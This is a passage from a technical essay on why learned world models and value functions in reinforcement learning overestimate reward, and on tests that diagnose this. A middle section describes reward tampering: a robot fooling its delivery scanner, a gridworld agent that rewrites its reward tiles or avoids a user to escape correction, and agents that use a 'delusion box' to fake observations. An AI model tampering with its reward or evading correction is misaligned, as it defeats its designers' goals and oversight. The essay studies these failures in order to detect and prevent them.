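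In the ten-corridor example, the error that makes a corridor look best in $Q^A$ is independent of its error in $Q^B$, so the average estimate is 0, the correct value. When the actions differ in value, the double estimator is too low. For two actions worth 1 and 0, with errors of variance 1, it picks the better action 76% of the time, so its average is 0.76. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) constructs an estimator whose bias lies between the two and can be zero if the designer sets one parameter correctly.

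More experience reduces the bias in a table of values because the estimates become less noisy. Q-learning with a table converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because their approximation errors may remain however many trips the robot makes.

### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

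Training a policy inside a model is also a kind of selection. Suppose the model overrates actions as often as it underrates them. Training moves the policy toward the actions with the best predicted results, which are disproportionately the ones the model overrates. This effect is called model exploitation, and it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ but not the model's predictions.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The policy practises in a video model that predicts the next camera images, and a separate classifier judges from these predictions whether the task has succeeded. Predictive losses train both the video model and the classifier. In one example, the video model shows the robot grasping an object, but the same actions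 fail in reality.

The researchers tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. During training, the policy's success rate in the video model could keep rising while its success rate in the benchmark's own simulator lagged behind. The two rates agreed more closely after the researchers recorded new attempts by the improved policy and trained the video model further on them.

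In an ablation on two groups of tasks, the benefit of extra data depended on which policy collected it. With 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, the final success rate was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 attempts by the same policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The original policy rarely visits the situations that the improved policy has learned to exploit, so its data do little to correct the model there.

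The policy learned useful behaviour despite model exploitation. Across four groups of tasks, the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Part of the improvement comes from starting some imagined attempts just before a typical failure, so that the video model's errors build up over fewer steps.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the video model fixed and reduce the rewards for suspicious predictions instead. They train another network to estimate how unreliable a short predicted clip is, using comparisons between earlier predictions and real recordings. If this score is $H$, between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

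$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where $\alpha$ is now the strength of the penalty, not an optimism weight. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.8$, an imagined success is worth 0.76 instead of 1. An imagined failure with a reward of 0 is still worth 0, so the method discounts false successes but does nothing about false failures.

Chen and colleagues' method averaged a 63.7% success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that never updates its video model and 48.7% before reinforcement learning. They chose the penalty strength separately for each group, which may have helped their method. On a real robot, their method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for that WoVR baseline and 27 for the original policy.

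In both studies, the original error is in the video model or the success classifier, and policy training turns it into an overestimate by steering the policy toward it. New experience can correct the error if the policy that exploits the error collects that experience and the model is then trained on it.

### Why more imagined practice does not help

More practice inside a fixed model is no substitute for new data. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, analysed this for language models that write machine-learning code. Running each program is expensive, so a second, frozen language model predicts its score. The predicted score equals the true score plus a systematic error of at most $B$ and some random noise. After $T$ training steps of size $\eta$, the average gap between the agent's true performance and the best possible satisfies

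$$J^\star - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{4}\Big)^{T}\Delta_0 \;+\; O(M^2B^2) \;+\; O(\eta V)$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap, $V$ is the variance of the gradient estimates, and $\mu$ and $M$ are constants that describe the task and the policy. The first term shrinks with more training and the last with smaller steps, but neither changes the term with $B$.

This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that every biased model does lasting harm. A model that overrates every program by the same amount does none, because the algorithm compares each score with the average of a group. Uneven errors can do lasting harm. Suppose a fixed model predicts that the earlier gamble has an average payoff of 0.35, when the true average is 0.2 and the safe option gives 0.3. Policy training then leads the agent to gamble, and longer training makes it gamble more consistently.

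Yang and colleagues correct the predicted scores by running the programs in about 10% of the groups. They fit a function that converts predicted scores into real ones, refit it as new results arrive, and give the real results more weight when predictions are less reliable. Under further assumptions, the bias term shrinks toward zero as training continues. The function never decreases as the predicted score rises, so only the real runs can reverse the order of two programs that the model ranks wrongly.

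The table shows their results for a 9-billion-parameter agent. Scores are average leaderboard percentiles in machine-learning competitions that were not part of training.

| Source of reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real execution | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Corrected predictions plus some real execution | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

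Predicted scores alone produced most of the improvement with less than a third of the compute. Adding a small amount of real execution more than closed the remaining gap.

### Gaps in the data

A model's errors are easiest to exploit where it has seen little data. Hansen and Wang, whose comparison of video models with and without reward prediction appeared earlier, argue that such gaps are the main reason these models produce convincing but false predictions. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

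- The encoder and decoder misrepresent the current scene, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training.
- The model largely ignores the agent's action and predicts a plausible future that does not depend on it.
- A longer prediction departs from what is physically possible, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Three measures from that comparison (change after re-encoding, instability during generation and disagreement between random seeds) also serve as warning signs, because they can be computed without knowing the true outcome. Hansen and Wang divide each measure by the amount of movement in the scene, since fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with prediction error.

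The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all training frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling all tasks equally during further training improved predictions and made the model more sensitive to actions, without any new data.

For ten entirely new tasks, the researchers collected 50 attempts per task in different ways and trained the model further on each set. They then measured the quality of its predictions as before, and how well a planner performed with the model:

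| New data | Gain over repeating the last frame (dB) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for unreliable predictions | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |

Adding data from random actions greatly improved the predictions, but the planner did worse than with no new data. The scores average only three attempts per task, so this difference could be partly chance. Another plausible reason is that random actions seldom reach the states a good plan passes through. Seeking out unreliable predictions worked better and did not require an expert.

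This error comes from situations missing from the data, and new experience corrects it if the agent visits them. An agent that undervalues an untried action may never try it. In unfamiliar situations, the model predicts from what it learned in similar cases, so missing data does not by itself raise the predicted reward. The model is likely to predict success in unfamiliar corridors if the data contains only successful trips, and crashes if it contains mostly crashes. Overestimates arise when the data is skewed towards success, or when optimization steers the policy towards unfamiliar situations where the model happens to predict high reward. Hansen and Wang's results come from a fairly small model and simulated tasks, so larger models and real robots may behave differently.

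### Accurate predictions of a corrupted reward

Suppose the robot earns its reward from a scanner at the loading bay and finds that a parcel label stuck to the scanner's window registers a delivery every second. The reward model learns from observed rewards, so it correctly predicts a high reward for sticking on the label. The agent's predicted return matches its measured return and is an overestimate only compared with the deliveries the designer wanted.

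*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the reward its designer intends. An agent can tamper with the function that computes the reward or with the information that reaches this function, such as the label.

In their main example, an agent in a small grid world should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Passing a user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

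One remedy is to judge imagined futures by the current reward function, so that a future change to the function brings no extra reward. If the agent then considers how a changed reward function would alter its later actions, it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks. If it ignores this effect, it has no reason to avoid the user or switch the tiles, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

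This remedy does not stop the robot from using the label, because the reward function itself remains unchanged. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this second form of tampering with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The agent can program the box to alter any observation before it arrives. They considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power:

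- An agent that maximizes reward sets its reward signal to the maximum.
- An agent with a goal defined by its observations makes the box produce those observations.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly makes the box produce a predictable sequence.
- An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the environment it is trying to learn about.

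The first agent can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, it starts at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. With an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. The agent can leave the rest of its observations unchanged, so its world model can stay accurate. The warehouse robot would likewise know that no parcel had arrived, whereas a robot with wishful thinking would believe that one had.

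Byrnes's case for predictive learning applies to the model's parameters but not automatically to the policy's. A robot that chooses its actions to reduce prediction error can change what its camera records, so it could lower the error by facing a blank wall.

In tampering, the error is in the data. More experience of the same kind reinforces it, because every false delivery confirms the reward model's prediction. Correcting it requires a source of information the agent has not altered, such as a count of the parcels.

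Everitt and colleagues mention a remedy from Hibbard (2012), which is to define the agent's utility in terms of its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. With that definition, a robot that understood what the label did would gain nothing from using it. But its reward would then depend on the world model's outputs, which is the first half of Byrnes's condition, so keeping return-maximizing gradients out of the model would matter more for this agent than for most.

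### A reward model that predicts too little

Predictive training can also produce large errors in the opposite direction. MBPO, a baseline for several optimistic methods, trains its policy and critic mostly on transitions from a learned model. It works well on the robot tasks in OpenAI Gym, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) found that it often did no better than a random policy on seven of fifteen tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine.

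In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2026) traced part of the failure to the reward model. MBPO uses one network to predict both the change in state and the reward, and the two can have very different scales. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must stand up, state prediction errors dominated training, and the predicted rewards stayed near zero although many observed rewards were clearly positive.

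About 95% of the critic's data came from the model. If the true reward is 0.8 per step and the model predicts 0, the average reward in this mixture is 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic would learn a value of 4 instead of 80. A critic that predicts almost no return for any action provides little signal for improving the policy.

The model still predicted rewards near zero even when trained on additional data from a successful agent, which contained many high rewards. Rescaling the reward and each part of the state to have similar variation made the reward predictions accurate. The critic's estimates then rose, and the humanoid began to learn. Predicting the next state directly instead of the change in state improved the results further. With both changes, MBPO outperformed soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks and kept its good results on Gym. It still failed on two tasks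 with a hopping robot, partly because the readings from a contact sensor jump suddenly.

Accurate reward predictions lower the loss, so the model's error comes from how training balanced two predictions. The error made the agent pessimistic because rewards in these tasks are never negative. If the robot instead received −1 for every minute of delay, reward predictions stuck near zero would make it too optimistic.

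## Testing a trained agent for wishful thinking

An agent that expects more reward than it gets may have a biased model, but several other faults cause the same symptom. Four tests help to tell them apart. The easiest is a gradient check, which needs only the code. The others compare predicted with measured return on fresh episodes, test the model on held-out transitions, and retrain with a swapped reward. Researchers routinely compare predicted with measured return, and they have published tests similar to the held-out one. The gradient check and the reward swap follow from the definitions.

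### Trace each loss to the parameters it changes

An engineer can compute the gradient of each loss separately on one batch of data and record its size for the encoder, transition model, reward model, value function and policy. A nonzero gradient from the policy loss on the encoder or transition model is a warning sign. In agents like Dreamer this gradient exists but the optimizer never applies it, so the engineer also needs the earlier check that a policy update leaves the model unchanged. By running the program's whole update with only the policy loss switched on, the engineer can also detect stored gradients. Optimizers with momentum keep moving parameters after their gradient reaches zero, so the engineer needs to reset the optimizer before this check.

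If the model does change, one can find the direction of the bias by taking a small step along the applied update, with the policy held fixed, and checking whether predicted return rises or falls. It usually rises, but it can fall, as with the missing stop-gradient in DreamerV3's loss.

Published methods show what to look for. The model loss in *Optimistic World Models* is the actor's loss with the policy's log-probability replaced by the model's. Eysenbach and colleagues add the estimated value of the imagined next state to the model's loss, but only after 200,000 batches, so a check at the start of training would miss it. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* applies its optimistic updates while the agent is in use, so a model can pass every check during training and change later.

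The gradient check misses biases that enter through the data, so the engineer also has to read the code that selects and weights transitions.

### Compare predicted with measured return

Research on actor-critic agents, which train a policy against a learned value function, offers a standard measurement. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) compares the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that follow the current policy. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes how to track the bias during training with separate analysis episodes. If $R_i$ is the return the agent measures after taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the estimated bias is

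$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\hat Q(s_i,a_i) - R_i\big]$$

*Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) divides the bias by the size of the average return, which makes tasks with different reward scales comparable.

The estimated value and the measured return must refer to the same quantity. With constant rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode cut off after 100 steps leaves out 37% of the return, so a correct estimate would look 58% too high. The values in soft actor-critic include a bonus for varied actions, so the measured return must include it too.

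The predicted and actual returns must also be for the same policy. TD-MPC2 acts through a planner, but its value function estimates the return of the learned policy that guides the planner. Suppose the estimate is 100, the learned policy's actual return is 40 and the planner's is 90. The estimate is then 150% above the learned policy's return but only 11% above the planner's.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the learned policy for 100 episodes and found that TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high. The overestimate was 15% on a hopping task with 4 action dimensions, 231% on a dog-trotting task with 36, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61. TD-MPC2 trains its transition model on a predictive loss, so even this large an overestimate is not evidence of a return-maximizing gradient. The paper attributes it to the use of the planner to collect data. The data contain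 few of the actions the learned policy would take, so little corrects the value function's errors about those actions.

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) measured the return of the policy that actually acts. They added a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without one. Its value estimates became too high in nearly every environment and its scores usually fell, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Using the lowest of ten value estimates in the training targets and the planner greatly reduced this overestimation. On humanoid tasks with hands, the normalized score rose from 0.38 to 0.58, though this version included a few other small changes.

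A gap between predicted and measured return can come from the model or the value function. Let $\hat s_H$ be the state the model imagines after $H$ steps, $s_H$ the state the agent really reaches, and $R_H$ the return it measures from there. On average, the gap is the sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t(\hat r_t - r_t)}_{\text{predicted rewards}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^H\big[\hat v(\hat s_H) - \hat v(s_H)\big]}_{\text{predicted state}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^H\big[\hat v(s_H) - R_H\big]}_{\text{value function}}$$

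If only the last part is large, the value function is at fault and the model is not.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward predictions of Dreamer-style agents on four simulated control tasks. For each training run, the policy acted inside the model for 50 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, and the researchers then executed the same actions in the simulator. The predicted rewards were systematically too high, even though the model had learned from predictive losses. When the model received a real observation before each one-step prediction, its reward predictions were accurate.

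Berger and colleagues suggest that long imagined sequences drift toward familiar states, which for a trained agent tend to have high rewards. Two other effects could contribute. The policy had trained inside the model, so it may have learned to exploit the model's errors. It also chose each action in response to an imagined state, so when those actions were replayed in the simulator, it could not react if the real body moved differently. That lowers the measured reward even if the model's errors have no preferred direction. Letting the policy react to real states removes this second effect.

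### Check held-out transitions for a tilt

A model has a tilt if its errors favour outcomes with higher value. To look for one, the engineer needs transitions that the model did not train on, collected by a fixed behaviour policy that did not use the model to choose its actions. This prevents model exploitation from influencing the result. For each transition, the error is

$$e = \mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim p_\phi}\big[\hat v(\hat s')\big] - \hat v(s')$$

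The same frozen value function $\hat v$ scores both the prediction and the real outcome, so a correct model has an average error of zero even if $\hat v$ is inaccurate.

By the earlier formula, a return-maximizing gradient should cause an average error of $\alpha$ times the model's predicted variance of the outcome's value. In the gamble with $\alpha = 1$, the error and the variance are both 0.247. If the effective weight is the same everywhere, a plot of average error against predicted variance is a line with slope $\alpha$. For an accurate predictive model, the line is flat at zero.

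The engineer can sort the transitions by the values that a second model, trained on different data, predicts for them, and see whether the first model's errors grow with those values. The two models' random errors are independent, so they average out, while a bias that both models share remains. If the engineer sorted by the first model's own predictions, a noisy model without any bias would fail the test. Suppose every true value is 0, and the model predicts 1 for half the transitions and −1 for the rest. Its average error is 0, but its error rises from −1 to 1 as its predicted value rises.

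*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a related test for video models of robots. It takes an action that succeeds and alters it so that it should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. Automated judges, which agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, then check whether the predicted video still shows success. Videos from DreamDojo, a 2-billion-parameter model, correctly showed failure in 48.7% of cases. After further training on successful demonstrations by one type of robot, the model's task completion score under normal actions rose from 14 to 92, but its videos showed failure in only 23.1% of the altered cases. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the figure was 12.8% both before and after this training.

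Yang and colleagues attribute this bias to robot datasets that consist mostly of successes. The data alone can therefore cause it. If the held-out transitions also excluded failures, the model would appear accurate despite the bias, so this test needs unfiltered records.

### Swap the rewards and retrain

To find out whether reward caused a tilt, the engineer can train the model twice on the same transitions with opposite rewards. A correct transition model should not depend on which outcome pays. In the gamble, the event of interest has a true probability of 0.2. When it pays 1, training with $\alpha = 1$ gives $q = \sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$. When the alternative pays instead, training maximizes

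$$(1-q) + 0.2\log q + 0.8\log(1-q)$$

which gives $0.2 - q = q(1-q)$, and therefore $q = 1-\sqrt{0.8} = 0.106$. The model's belief about the same event changes by a factor of four, although the data are identical.

| Training | $q$ when the event pays | $q$ when its alternative pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive loss | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Optimism weight 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.185 | 0.032 |
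| Optimism weight 1 | 0.447 | 0.106 | 0.342 |
| The paying outcome counts twice | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |

The gradient check would not detect the bias in the last row, but the reward swap does because the weights change with the rewards. If the dataset lacks failures, swapping the rewards changes nothing, so the swap distinguishes optimism caused by the data from optimism caused by the training signal.

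The swap works only if nothing else changes. An agent that collected new data after the swap would visit different situations, so the engineer should relabel the rewards in the existing data instead of collecting more. Both runs should also use the same actions in their imagined rollouts, because once the policy stops choosing the gamble there, training no longer biases the model's prediction about it. Pairs of runs with identical rewards and different random seeds show how much the predictions vary by chance. If the bias is too small to distinguish from that variation, larger rewards will increase it, unless the program rescales returns.

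Changing the rewards can shift a model's predictions harmlessly, because learning to predict different rewards can change what the encoder represents, and a small model may use its capacity for different details. The shift is wishful thinking only if predictions move consistently toward higher-reward outcomes. Reversing the sign of the rewards also won't reveal some biases, such as VaGraM's bias toward the loading bay, which is the same whether arriving there is good or bad.

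*Discovering Agents* (2022) provides a formal basis for testing an agent by swapping its rewards. It classifies a variable in a causal model as a decision if the mechanism that sets it responds to changes in other mechanisms, such as the one that determines utility. A policy should respond to a change in rewards, but if the transition model also responds, it is representing outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

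Mayraz (2011) ran a similar experiment on people in *Wishful Thinking*. Participants saw past prices of a financial asset and were paid for accurate forecasts. They also received an award that rose with the future price for some and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices than those who gained from low ones. The bias was smaller for charts with less uncertainty, as the variance formula suggests. But paying more for accuracy did not reduce the bias, whereas a larger weight on accuracy would reduce it in the gamble objective.

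In the closest published experiment on world models, Eysenbach and colleagues moved the goal in a gridworld and reused the old optimistic model. They tested whether the old model was still useful, but not whether retraining would have changed its predictions.

### What defeats the tests

Many models predict encoded states whose numbers have no known meaning, so the engineer can't directly see whether a prediction is too favourable. Berger and colleagues added a decoder that turns the encoded state into the positions of the body's parts, with a negligible effect on the agent's performance. They trained the decoder together with the model, which lets the decoder influence the encoding. An auditor could instead train a decoder afterwards, using a stop-gradient to keep it from changing the encoding.

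Another approach is to encode the real outcome and compare it with the prediction. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting points per task. They ranked the sequences by the distance between the outcome's encoding and the goal's, using either predicted outcomes or encoded real ones, and compared each ranking with the true physical results. For the model LeWM on an arm-reaching task, the correlation was 0.464 with predicted outcomes and 0.975 with encoded real ones, so most of the loss in correlation came from prediction. On a task with a cube, both correlations were near zero, so distances in the encoding were uninformative even without prediction errors.

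This comparison can miss a biased encoder. If the encoder makes every image look like a valuable state, the prediction and the encoded outcome may match perfectly. Low error can also mean that the encoding has collapsed. When Min and colleagues removed the term that prevents collapse in LeWM, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the agent succeeded less often on every task.

Value-equivalent models are not designed to match real transitions, so a large transition error is not a sign of failure, and swapping the rewards should change the model. The engineer can still compare the model's predicted rewards and values with observed rewards and returns, and check whether the predictions are too high on average.

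Rare outcomes are hard to test because held-out data contain few of them. Suppose the robot falls on one trip in 1,000, and each fall has a reward of −1. With $\alpha = 1$, the model would predict one fall in 2,000 trips. The difference between the predicted and actual fall rates would reach two standard errors only after about 16,000 held-out trips. The reward swap needs no new falls because it compares two models directly. If the reward for falling were +1 instead, the model would predict about one fall in 32 trips.

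Warning signs of thin coverage can fail too. Hansen and Wang's signals tracked prediction error well over sequences of 24 frames. But Berger and colleagues found that over 50 imagined steps, disagreement among several models stayed low or fell while the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. The imagined sequences had returned to familiar states, where the models' predictions agreed.

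### Telling four errors apart

An agent can have several of these errors at once, and sparse data makes a bias toward high returns worse. Blocking a return-maximizing gradient removes the cause of this bias, but predictions stay biased where the agent has no data to correct them. After blocking the gradient, the engineer should therefore retrain the model from scratch.

| Error | Gradient check | Predicted minus measured return | Held-out transitions, fixed policy | Reward swap | Remedy |
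|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tilt | Return-maximizing gradient on the model, or no leak if reward-dependent weights cause the tilt | Usually positive | Good outcomes too likely, especially where the result is uncertain | Predictions move toward whatever pays | Block the gradient or remove the weights, then retrain |
| Model exploitation | No leak | Positive for the trained policy, much smaller for a fixed one | No consistent tilt | No consistent movement toward reward | Collect data with the current policy and update the model |
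| Maximization bias | No leak, but a maximum over estimates in the value target | Positive, mainly in the value function's part | No consistent tilt | No consistent movement toward reward | Use double estimates or the lowest of several |
| Thin coverage | No leak | Positive or negative | Large errors in rare situations, optimistic if failures are missing | No consistent movement toward reward | Add failures and missing situations, and sample rare tasks more often |
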